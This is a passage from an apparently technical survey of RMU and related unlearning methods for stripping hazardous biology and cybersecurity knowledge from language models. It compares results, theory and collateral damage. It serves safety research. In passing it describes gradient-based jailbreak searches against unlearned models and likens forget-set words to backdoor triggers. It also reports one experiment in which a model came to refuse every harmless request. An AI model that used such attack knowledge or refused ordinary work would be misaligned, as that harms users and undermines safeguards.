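Li and colleagues also tried RMU on three ordinary groups of MMLU subjects, using openly licensed textbooks as forget sets. Zephyr's score fell from 38.8% to 27.0% in physics, from 56.7% to 27.8% in law and from 60.2% to 27.3% in economics, but scores in related subjects also fell. The method can apparently lower a model's score in any subject for which someone can collect enough text. Choosing a forget set is therefore as much a policy decision as an engineering one, because a developer could use the same program to remove a subject for commercial or political reasons.

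### The three methods RMU beat

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three other unlearning methods on Zephyr. They didn't try the other three on larger models because all of them did so badly.

LLMU, the method of Yao and colleagues that combines gradient ascent with random replies, barely lowered Zephyr's hazard scores. The biology score fell by only 4.2 points, while MMLU fell by 13.4 and the conversation score dropped to the lowest possible grade. But Yao and colleagues designed LLMU for question-and-answer pairs, and the forget sets contained scientific papers and passages from GitHub, so Li and colleagues had to remove the question-and-answer format from part of the loss. They also cut each text to 200 characters. They tried four learning rates, three training lengths and three weights for the forget term, so the failure probably wasn't due to one unlucky setting. It may still be due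 more to the mismatch between method and data than to gradient ascent itself.

SCRUB comes from image classification. Like RMU, it keeps a frozen copy of the original model, which acts as a teacher for the copy in training, the student. It alternates between pushing the student's predictions away from the teacher's on the forget set and bringing them back together on the retain set. SCRUB removed about half of Zephyr's above-chance score in biology but only a quarter in cybersecurity. Earlier work had found that it performs poorly without most of the relevant training samples, which anyone unlearning a whole field is unlikely to have. Li and colleagues suggest this dependence as one reason for its failure.

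SCRUB's results also show why a multiple-choice test isn't enough to check for damage. The model still answered 51.2% of MMLU questions correctly, but its conversation grade of 1.43 means it could barely hold a conversation.

RMU's forget loss can't fall below zero, which probably helped the method. The loss reaches zero at a target the researchers chose beforehand, and the push on the activations weakens as they approach it. Gradient ascent has no natural end, because a model can always make a text less likely, and the student in SCRUB can always move further from the teacher. The people running these methods therefore have to decide when to stop. SCRUB's developers recommend ending the forget steps early, and Li and colleagues used them for only half of the 600 steps in their main setup.

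Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) is the most interesting of the three alternatives because it is designed to locate the knowledge in particular weights. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup developed it for image classifiers. SSD estimates how important each weight is for the forget set and for the retain set, then shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set toward zero. One setting controls how large the difference in importance must be for SSD to change a weight, and another controls how much the weight shrinks.

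SSD removed 35% of Zephyr's above-chance score in biology, 47% in cybersecurity and 53% on MMLU, so in relative terms it damaged general knowledge more than either target. If hazardous knowledge sat in its own set of weights, much as fact editing once seemed to promise, SSD should have been able to find and weaken them without much effect on anything else.

The result fits the view that facts share weights, but it comes from one attempt with one measure of importance, and a better measure might have picked out different weights. Li and colleagues themselves adapted the method to language models, replacing its original loss with one based on how well the model predicts text, and searched six values for each of its two settings. The comparison does show that RMU beat a localized method without estimating which weights held the knowledge.

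### What RMU took from fact editing

Li and colleagues draw on fact editing in two ways. They cite Meng and colleagues' ROME paper for the idea that a model's representations encode knowledge of the world, and they train only the MLPs, "as those encode knowledge in the model."

Li and colleagues borrowed the first idea rather loosely. Meng and colleagues used activations to trace how a model recalls a fact, but they justified ROME with an argument about weights, which they treated as a store of key-value pairs. Li and colleagues adopted the general idea that knowledge shows up in activations, but not the account of where each fact is stored.

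RMU inherits its restriction to MLPs from fact editing, but that restriction does not specify which of an MLP's matrices to change. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a later study of representation misdirection, updates the down-projection matrices in layer *l* and the two layers before it, and attributes this choice to Li and colleagues. Its experiments set *l* to 7, so they updated layers 5 to 7. The down-projection is the second of an MLP's two matrices, and ROME edits the same one.

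The evidence for this is indirect, since *Beyond Forgetting* uses its own version of the method. For example, it averages the activations of all the tokens in a text before comparing them with the target, whereas Li and colleagues compare them one token at a time. But if RMU does change the down-projections, as seems likely, the two methods change the same part of the layer. In the first layer they change, both leave the keys as they are and alter what the MLP adds to the activation in response.

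ROME uses an exact formula to add one new key-value pair, which limits it to a rank-one change. RMU doesn't have this limit, because it uses gradient descent to find weights that bring the activations of thousands of tokens close to the same random vector.

ROME and RMU are more alike in how they protect other knowledge, since both use a sample of Wikipedia articles to represent everything the model should keep. ROME limits how far an edit disturbs old outputs by using a matrix of typical keys estimated from Wikipedia text. RMU penalizes changes in activations on Wikitext.

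RMU has even more in common with MEMIT, which also sets a target for the activation at one layer and then changes the MLPs in a range of layers ending at that layer. Li and colleagues cite ROME but not MEMIT, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

RMU's success doesn't confirm that MLPs store knowledge, which was the reason for choosing them. The forget loss only requires weights that can change the activations at layer *l*, whether or not those weights stored any knowledge of virology before. The same caution applies to ROME's successful edits.

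### What it took from representation engineering

Li and colleagues say RMU was inspired by representation engineering, an approach that Zou and colleagues set out in 2023. Several people, including Andy Zou, Alexander Pan and Mantas Mazeika, worked on both projects. Representation engineers study patterns across a whole activation rather than individual neurons. They look for a pattern that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, often by contrasting prompts, and then try to change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

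CUT applied this approach directly, with expertise as the concept. Li and colleagues also drew on activation addition, which Turner and colleagues used to steer a model without training by adding a vector to its activations while it ran. The steering lasts only while the vector is being added. RMU trains a similar effect into the weights, so a provider can serve the model as usual, and the retain loss confines the effect as far as possible to hazardous text.

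When RMU replaced the novice direction with a random vector, it kept representation engineering's method of controlling a model through its activations but stopped trying to interpret them. The "misdirection" in its name refers to making the activations on hazardous text unusable, whatever they represented before. Li and colleagues could therefore stop a model from answering questions about virology without identifying how it represents that knowledge.

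## Why scrambled activations stop the answers

RMU leaves a model's later layers unchanged, so an unlearned model must get virology questions wrong because of what those layers receive. Their only information about a prompt comes from the activations at RMU's chosen layer. If these activations are nearly the same for every hazardous text, they contain almost no information about the specific question.

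Misdirection trains a model to move the activations at one layer to an unrelated target on text from a chosen field (the forget set), while keeping activations on other text close to where they were. Making a model stop placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris shows how this differs from the alternatives. A model that has learned to refuse can still retrieve "Paris" but writes an apology instead. After a ROME edit, the activation at "Tower" carries Rome, and the later layers extract that wrong answer as usual. Deletion would remove the association from the weights, so the model would have to guess, as it would for a tower it had never read about. Misdirection would give "Tower" the same activation as every other word in the forget set, so the later layers couldn't extract Paris, Rome or any other city from it, though the weights that link the tower to Paris might still be intact.

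### From a fixed target to unconfident answers

In their 2024 paper, Dang and colleagues tried to explain mathematically why RMU models give wrong or nonsensical answers. They assume that unlearning has worked almost perfectly, so that every token in a hazardous text has the activation

$$h = c\,u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I)$$

Here *cu* is RMU's target and ε is a small random error, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread depends on η. Let *g* stand for all the layers after the chosen one, and *W* for the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Then

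$$\text{scores} = W g(cu + \varepsilon) \approx W g(cu) + W J \varepsilon$$

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g* at the target. The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt, since *c* and *u* never change. Only the second term varies, and because ε is random, it has nothing to do with the question.

Suppose the first term gives the letters A, B, C and D the scores 3.0, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.7. If the errors shift each score by about 0.01, the model answers A every time. If they shift the scores by 0.5, its answer changes from one question to the next, but without any link to the right answer. In both cases, the model gets about 25% of the questions right.

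Only the last step of this argument is exact. If the errors are normal and *g* is replaced by a straight-line approximation, the scores are normally distributed too. That approximation holds only for small errors. The argument also depends heavily on its starting assumption, an idealization that Dang and colleagues do not derive. In a real model, ε probably varies with the text, and any part that varies this way could still carry information about the question.

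Dang and colleagues also argue that a larger *c* could make the scores more random, because it increases the variance of *cu*. This argument is less convincing, because *cu* doesn't vary between prompts. A larger *c* could still affect the scores through *J*, but they acknowledge that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

To test the idea, the researchers gave Zephyr-7B all 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, let it write 30 tokens in reply to each, and recorded the highest score at every step. After RMU, these top scores were generally lower than in the original model, which fits a loss of confidence. They were also less spread out. The narrower spread is hard to explain if RMU makes the scores more random, but it would be expected if nearly identical activations enter the later layers each time.

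The top score is also an imperfect measure of confidence. Scores of 12 and 10 for two tokens give the same probabilities as scores of 7 and 5, since only the difference between the scores matters. So the experiment shows that RMU changes the scores in the expected direction, but it doesn't show exactly how uncertain the model has become.

The same assumption could explain why one kind of automated jailbreak struggles against RMU. The attack searches for a jailbreak string by using gradients to estimate which token change would make a harmful reply more likely. If the activations end up near *cu* whatever the tokens are, these gradients are close to zero and give the search little guidance. Dang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments to support this argument. A working string could still exist, and the argument doesn't apply to attackers who don't use gradients.

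### Why later layers need a longer target

When Dang and colleagues raised the steering coefficient *c*, which lengthens the target, Zephyr's WMDP scores fell further, but so did its MMLU score. The activations on hazardous text also pointed more and more in the direction of *u*, until the cosine between the two was mostly close to 1. The assumption therefore seems realistic at high values of *c*, at least about direction.

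They also derived a formula linking *c* to this alignment by replacing the later layers with a linear approximation and solving for the best *c* while holding the activations fixed. RMU instead fixes *c* and trains the activations, so the measured alignment is better evidence than the derivation.

How long the target has to be depends on how easily a disturbance upsets the layers above it. Dang and colleagues measure this as noise sensitivity. They take the average activation $\hat h$ on hazardous texts, add a fixed noise vector ξ, and calculate how much the output of a later layer changes relative to its original size:

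$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(\hat h + \xi) - g(\hat h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat h)\rVert^2}$$

In this formula, *g* covers only the layers up to the one under test. If the output of *g* moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5), Φ is 1/25, or 0.04. In the original versions of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, deeper layers were less sensitive to the same disturbance, so RMU should need a larger *c* there.

Results for Zephyr are consistent with this. With *c* fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers they were already longer than 6.5 and hardly changed, so the forget loss stayed high.

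The loss allows training to shrink a long activation, and Dang and colleagues observe the failure but don't prove that it has to happen. One possible reason is that an MLP can more easily add the same vector to every token's activation than cancel what the earlier layers have built up, which differs from token to token. Suppose an activation has length 3 and training adds a vector of length 6.5 at right angles to it. The result has a cosine of 0.91 with the added vector, so it points mostly in the added direction. If the activation has length 20, the cosine is only 0.31, and most of the original pattern remains.

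Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target proportional to the length of the original activation:

$$\text{target} = \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}\rVert\,u$$

They tried values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 for β and reported results for 5. With β at 5, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and one of length 20 gets a target of length 100. The method takes no more computation than RMU. Someone still has to choose β by trial and error, but not a separate *c* for every layer.

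On average, Adaptive RMU lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy by a further 13.1% in layers 3 to 10 and 15.6% in layers 11 to 31, compared with RMU. For cybersecurity the figures were 3.6% and 9.6%. At layer 7, where both methods work, the scores were:

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

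The further drop in biology came with a loss of 1.8 points on MMLU. The comparison in later layers also somewhat favors the new method, because it keeps RMU's coefficient at 6.5. A researcher using RMU there would raise the coefficient, much as RMU's developers used 300 for Yi-34B.

Scaling the target doesn't make every layer usable either. In Llama-3-8B, Adaptive RMU reduced biology accuracy from 71.2% to 28.2% when applied at layer 5, but only to about 63–65% at layers 10 to 13. In Yi-6B, accuracy fell to 26.1% at layer 7 and 26.2% at layer 9, but stayed at 63.3%, almost the original score, at layer 8. Length matters, but length alone can't explain such a large gap between neighbouring layers.

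### Independence asks for less than collapse

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, November 2026) gives a result that does not assume that errors are normally distributed. It starts from what a model needs to reproduce a memorized text. If the text continues "her father was a florist", the activation after "a" must contain some information about "florist". If the activations were statistically independent of the words that follow, the model could do no better than guess.

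They measure this dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect complicated relationships as well as simple correlations. With suitable settings it is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. For the settings that Shkabrii and colleagues use, their result amounts to

$$\text{HSIC} \;\le\; \frac{p_{\max}}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - c\,u\rVert^2$$

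The vectors $z_j$ are the activations at *m* positions in the hazardous text, $p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common next token, and σ sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. The average on the right is RMU's forget loss, up to a constant, so a small RMU loss guarantees that the activations contain little information about the next token.

The proof uses the fact that points are never more spread out around their own average than around any other fixed point, including the target *cu*. If all the activations lie close to the target, they also lie close to each other and vary too little to signal different words.

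Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that HSIC limits how many more next words a model can predict correctly than it would by guessing. That limit includes a factor for how abruptly the predictions change between similar activations. If this factor grew while HSIC fell, the model could still reproduce the text, although that didn't happen in their experiments with their own method.

These proofs are complete, but they apply to RMU only indirectly. They concern activations at the final layer, whereas RMU works on a middle layer, and the layers in between could magnify small remaining differences. The bound is also informative only when the activations are, on average, within about σ of the target, because HSIC can't exceed $p_{\max}$ here in any case.

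RMU's aim is also stricter than independence requires. One of their examples concerns a fictitious writer whose father is a florist and whose mother is a game developer. If RMU moves all the activations to one point, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to give the same answer about each parent's occupation. Independence only requires that the activations contain no information about the true occupations, so the model could still give a different answer for each parent, as long as the answers were unrelated to the true ones.

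Shkabrii and colleagues built a method, PINT, that lowers HSIC directly and has no fixed target. In one test it made a model describe the writer's father as an actor and his mother as a professor of literature. They compared PINT with RMU on a small model that had learned the occupation and university subject of 1,024 fictitious people. The task was to forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their subjects. Both methods brought accuracy on the occupations close to chance. Accuracy on the subjects fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, even after a search for better settings, but only to 97% with PINT.

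This supports the view that collapse destroys more than necessary, but it doesn't isolate collapse as the cause, because PINT also operates at a different layer from RMU. The test is also hard for RMU because the same names occur in the forget set and the retain set. PINT also worked on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, where it cut the cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% and the MMLU score by 0.2 points.

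### One word in a harmless question

Hazardous and harmless texts can share much more than names. Dang and colleagues tried Adaptive RMU on Zephyr with retain sets from biology and cybersecurity in place of Wikitext. At 26 of the 29 layers they tested, the biology score stayed at 62% or higher. At layers 6 and 10 it fell to just under 30%, but MMLU also fell to about 30%. Training either failed to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text or scrambled them on nearly all text.

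They blame overlapping vocabulary. On average, 20.8% of the words in a biology retain text also appeared in a given forget text, compared with 27.5% for cybersecurity. They give no figure for Wikitext, so it is hard to judge how high these overlaps are. But if RMU distinguishes texts partly by their words, a single word from the forget set could disrupt the model's answer to an ordinary question.

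Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, following up an observation by Thaker and colleagues. They took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The name is common in the biology forget set. In the earlier question about why dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen, "Salt becomes stronger in the cold" might become "SARS-CoV-2". The right answer is unchanged and the question is, if anything, easier.

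The table gives accuracy for Zephyr-7B. The last column shows models trained with the remedy that Dang and colleagues propose.

| Model | MMLU | With the added word | With the added word, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

The original model did slightly better with the added word, while RMU lost 9.5 points and Adaptive RMU lost 13.4. NPO, a more controlled form of gradient ascent, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer replies such as "I don't know", lost much more. So methods that don't scramble activations have this weakness too. But the ordinary MMLU test shows almost no damage to any of the four unlearned models.

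Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model on data that pairs a trigger word with a chosen output. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. RMU's forget loss similarly pairs the words of hazardous texts with *cu*, although nobody intends them as triggers. The retain loss is meant to protect ordinary uses of those words, but only if they occur in the retain set. That set, Wikitext, dates from 2016, so it doesn't contain the term "SARS-CoV-2". A word that is common in both sets might do less harm, so these figures may overstate the effect of a typical word.

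The mathematics behind this account is weaker than the experiment. Dang and colleagues assume that a forget-set word adds small random noise to the activations, and use a linear approximation to conclude that the model's outputs shift at random. They support the assumption by noting that the changes looked roughly normal and centred near zero along the two main directions of variation. But a backdoor trigger has a specific effect, so if "SARS-CoV-2" triggers RMU's target, it should push activations towards *cu* rather than in random directions. The theory correctly predicts that a larger *c* makes the problem worse, which is a reason to apply RMU in early layers, where a small *c* is enough.

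Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds normally distributed noise to the frozen model's activations on harmless text during training. The model being trained has to match these slightly noisy targets, which is meant to make it less sensitive to small disturbances. The remedy recovered less than half of the lost accuracy with RMU and most of it with Adaptive RMU. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, helped RMU a little but made Adaptive RMU worse.

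It isn't clear why the noise works. RMU's retain loss is a squared distance, so the noise doesn't change the expected gradient. Any benefit has to come from making individual training steps more erratic. Slightly weaker forgetting may also explain part of the gain, since RMU's WMDP score rose from 28.2% to 29.8% with the noise.

Dang and colleagues describe the remedy as theoretically guaranteed, but by their own formula, the probability that the noise-trained model resists the effect of a forget-set word can never exceed one half. It is about 35% when both kinds of noise are equally strong and the word doesn't change the model's sensitivity. The measured scores are a much better reason to use the method than this guarantee. One drawback is that models trained with the noise regained hazardous knowledge faster when researchers retrained them on the forget set.

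### A target vector with a meaning

The change from CUT to RMU suggested that the direction of the target doesn't matter, but *Beyond Forgetting*, first released in January 2026, reports that it does matter for other behaviour. Its experiments used vectors that stand for concepts such as truthfulness. To find each vector, the researchers collected prompts with and without the concept, trained a simple classifier to tell their activations apart, and used the classifier's weights as the direction.

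They set the target to the original activation plus *c* times the concept vector, so different texts keep different targets, unlike with RMU's use of *u*. The table compares this with adding a random vector in the same way. All figures are percentages, and the WMDP columns average biology and cybersecurity.

| Model and concept | Behaviour measured | Original | Random vector | Concept vector | WMDP, random | WMDP, concept |
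|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | Right answers about common misconceptions | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, positive sentiment | Negative film reviews labelled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 25.4 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 34.0 | 31.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, capital cities | Capital given when shown only a country's name | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 25.9 | 27.4 |

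The WMDP scores started at 54.4% for Zephyr and 58.7% for Llama, so both kinds of vector removed most of the score above chance, and neither was consistently better. The earlier conclusion therefore holds for lowering WMDP scores, but it came from tests of hazardous knowledge, general knowledge and conversation, which might not reveal a change in truthfulness or sentiment. CUT's novice direction may have had its own unmeasured side effects.

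The side effects also appeared on harmless prompts, which the retain loss is meant to protect. A model that refuses every harmless request isn't much use, whatever its WMDP score. The researchers think that choosing a suitable direction could make an unlearned model more truthful, but that someone could use the same method to make it less truthful. The benefit has limits. A vector taken from worked examples of arithmetic raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics problems from 10.1% to 47.2%, but its WMDP score fell only from 64.4% to 41.6% and its MMLU score dropped by 13 points.

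Any direction may work, but it has to stay the same throughout training. In one experiment, the researchers drew a new random vector at every training step instead of keeping the first. Zephyr's WMDP score then fell by only 1.3 points, compared with 27.9 for a fixed vector, and its activations on hazardous text barely changed.

In the other, they removed the part of each activation that lay along a vector, instead of adding a vector to the activation. Removing a random direction lowered Zephyr's WMDP score only to 50.2%, while removing the truthfulness direction lowered it to 32.9%. This is probably because very little of an activation lies along any particular random direction, so removing that part barely changes the activation. The result fits the idea that misdirection works by strongly disturbing activations, and that direction affects forgetting mainly when it determines how strong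 the disturbance is.

A random target can also have side effects. In one sentiment test, Mistral-7B correctly labelled 89.8% of positive film reviews before unlearning. After unlearning with a random vector, it answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of those reviews, although its MMLU score was still 51.3%, down from 59.6%.

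## What unlearning damages besides its target

RMU is meant to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text and leave its other knowledge intact. Researchers who edit facts check for damage to other knowledge by testing the model on neighbouring facts, such as the Louvre's location after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's. Each neighbouring fact has one right answer, and nobody disputes that the model should keep it.

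Unlearning the hazardous part of a field is specific if the model loses that knowledge but answers all other questions as before, including harmless ones from the same textbooks. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) divides what the model should keep into a neighbor set, which is related to the unlearned material, and a world set, which is largely independent of it. A method can preserve the world set and still ruin the neighbor set, so each needs its own test.

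Testing whether unlearning damages related harmless knowledge requires deciding which knowledge is hazardous, and people disagree about this even for WMDP's own questions. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes a significant portion of WMDP as benign specialist knowledge that people may want for study or defence.

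If 20 in 128 is the typical share of harmless questions, a perfectly specific method shouldn't lower the cybersecurity score to 25%. Gemma 2 9B, the model in the first of these papers, started at 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 30%. If it answered every harmless question correctly, it would score 37%.

### RMU's losses by subject

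Li and colleagues reported RMU's effect on four MMLU subjects close to its targets. They also tested the models on WMDP's chemistry questions, which RMU did not target. Each cell gives the percent accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
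| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU left college biology, computer science and chemistry mostly intact. It was much more precise than the three rival methods, which lowered Zephyr's college biology score by 14 to 22 points. But Zephyr lost 97% of its above-chance score in virology, compared with 84% on WMDP's biology questions. RMU therefore removed proportionally more of the introductory virology Zephyr should have kept than of the hazardous biology it targeted. Yi fell below chance in virology, and Mixtral lost 63% of its above-chance score.

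The overall MMLU score barely reflects this because it averages over many other subjects. *ICCU* notes that MMLU has 57 subjects and roughly 14,000 questions. Only 166 of them are about virology and 100 about computer security. Zephyr answered 44 fewer virology questions and 20 fewer computer security questions correctly, which lowers its overall score by less than half a point. Even a model that fell from full marks to guessing in both subjects would lose only about 1.4 points overall.

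Unlearning a harmless subject also damages related ones. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score by only 4.4 points, and removing physics lowered its mathematics score by 5.4 points. The damage to a related subject probably depends on how much it overlaps with the target, and law and jurisprudence overlap a great deal.

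### Harmless questions in hazardous company

A model can also know the answer to a harmless question and lose it when something hazardous appears in the same prompt. The experiment that added "SARS-CoV-2" to MMLU questions found a mild form of this. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, call the ability to keep answering in such company forget-adjacent utility. They measure the loss as

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = U_{\text{ret}} - U_{\text{adj}}$$

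where $U_{\text{ret}}$ is accuracy on ordinary prompts and $U_{\text{adj}}$ is accuracy on the same questions after the researchers add material related to the forget set. The right answers stay the same.

The paper uses three kinds of additions to the question: hazard-related content inside it, a whole WMDP question before it, and a short hazard-related cue before it. The table compares RMU with RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training, and with the paper's own method, RA².

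| Method | Plain MMLU | Content added | WMDP question first | Cue first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 |

RMU's accuracy on harmless questions dropped almost to chance when a WMDP question came before them. Part of that drop could come from the longer, more confusing prompt, but RA² scored 13.6 points higher on the same prompts. A likely cause is attention, which carries information from the scrambled activations of the hazardous question into the processing of the harmless one.

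Ling and colleagues asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green, and it answered "chlorophyll". When they put a preface about a biosecurity review before the same question, the model produced "This is a saaaa". This failure is harder to excuse than a breakdown after a question about weapons, which a provider might not mind.

RA² collects typical activations from the retain set and pulls each hazardous token's activation towards the nearest few of them, whereas RMU pulls it towards one distant random vector. With RA², the later layers receive activations they can process, but the model still lost 13.6 points when a WMDP question came first.

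Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage without relying on a fixed test. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question outside the forget set that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They generated harmless questions from keywords in the forget set, then trained another model to find more questions, on any topic, that made the unlearned models fail. They tested four unlearning methods, including RMU, for which they used the model Li and colleagues had released.

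They report that 75.2% of the keyword questions and 98.7% of the others drew extremely poor answers, mostly incomplete or gibberish. These are the study's main figures and are not specific to RMU. The second figure is also weak evidence of how common the holes are, because the researchers kept only questions from the search that had already received the worst possible grade. It does show that many such questions exist on topics far from the forget set. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar holes in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, which standard measures of usefulness also missed.

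### What Wikitext can't teach

RMU worked better with Wikitext as the retain set than with subject-specific text, even though subject-specific text is the obvious choice for protecting neighbouring topics. This is probably because similar texts in the forget and retain sets make RMU's two losses conflict.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, compared two retain sets on Zephyr. With Wikitext as the retain set, RMU lowered the biology score from 64.7% to 28.8%, and MMLU fell from 58.5% to 56.9%. With a retain set from the same field as the forget set, the biology score fell only to 48.5%, and MMLU dropped to 51.9%. Retaining related material interfered with forgetting, as expected. General knowledge also declined more, perhaps because retaining biology papers and programming passages does little to protect knowledge of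 history or law.

With Wikitext as the retain set, RMU can scramble the model's activations on too many texts. Suppose one feature of the activations responds to technical biology and another to viruses. Wikitext seldom activates either, so training can scramble the activations on any text with either feature while barely increasing the retain loss. Adding general biology papers to the retain set would increase the loss for scrambling everything with the first feature, but would still leave texts about viruses unprotected. The model could learn that a text about viruses may be safe only if the retain set also included harmless virology.

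Li and colleagues' biology retain set might not do this well either, because its keyword filter probably removed most papers close to the border. After RMU, the lengths of Yi-34B's activations on their subject-specific retain sets stayed roughly normal, even though training had not used those texts. The model's virology score still fell below chance.

Newer work favours a mixture of retained examples. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) concludes that a diverse retain set is crucial for balancing forgetting and usefulness. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning did more damage to retained examples the closer their activations were to those of the forget set, and proposes sampling the nearby examples more often during training. Both approaches still require choosing the examples. When Ko and colleagues added the holes they had found to the retain set and repeated the unlearning,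 new holes appeared.

Subject-specific text may also be more useful to a different kind of method. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a technique that changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It uses WMDP's cybersecurity retain set as a reference for normal activations, so no training step has to satisfy two opposing losses. Zephyr's cybersecurity score fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, and its MMLU score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. But RMU's subject scores show that a drop of less than one point on MMLU could still include a large loss in computer security.

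### An experiment on entanglement

All of this damage could be caused by entanglement, where a model uses the same internal structure for knowledge it should lose and knowledge it should keep. Interpretability researchers had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more harmful, but earlier experiments varied the data or the unlearning method, not the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and method fixed.

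They trained six small models, with 254 million weights each, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences counted as adjacent, and everything else was the retain set. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.

They used Selective Gradient Masking to separate biology from the rest. Training on a biology article changes only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off so that the model learns to work without them. All remaining articles train the whole model as usual. The six models used this technique for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training.

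Wybitul and colleagues confirmed with three measures that activations for biology lay further from those for other topics in models that had more of this training. The largest change came between 40% and 60%. They then used three methods to unlearn biology from every model and compared the damage at the same amount of forgetting, defined as a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology.

RMU and a form of gradient ascent did about a quarter as much damage to performance on retained text in the most disentangled models as in the ordinary model. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the damage was only 1.3 times lower in the most disentangled models, and the error ranges overlapped. One RMU result did not fit the pattern, because the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the most disentangled ones.

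This is good evidence that entanglement contributes to the damage, but the masking could have changed other things too. It was originally designed to concentrate knowledge in chosen weights, so the models may differ in where they store biology knowledge as well as in how much that knowledge overlaps with other topics. The researchers note that they could not change entanglement without changing anything else.

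The result is also weakest on the adjacent articles, the kind of material where RMU's known losses are worst. Gradient ascent again did about four times less damage there in the disentangled models, but RMU's damage followed no clear order across the models. Its effects may have been too small for the experiment to detect one.

For hazardous knowledge, the experiment implies that a developer can reduce the overlap during training, before anyone tries to unlearn anything. But the developer needs labels for the two kinds of text, and separating dangerous virology from useful virology is much harder than separating biology from other topics, as Wikipedia's labels do. Even in this experiment, biology moved only about two-thirds as far from the adjacent articles as from the rest, probably because some adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology. And labels can't separate dangerous text from useful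 text when a vaccine laboratory and an attacker would use the same piece of knowledge.

### Choosing which features to disturb

If the model already exists, a researcher can instead try to make the disturbance more selective. RMU pushes every number in an activation towards its random target. SRMU, a method from Chen and colleagues, pushes hardest on the numbers that are more active on hazardous text than on retained text.

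It first averages the activations over each set, giving $v_f$ for the forget set and $v_r$ for the retain set. In the version that worked best, the importance of each feature is

$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method divides all the importances by the largest one, then sets the target

$$T = c\,(V \odot I)$$

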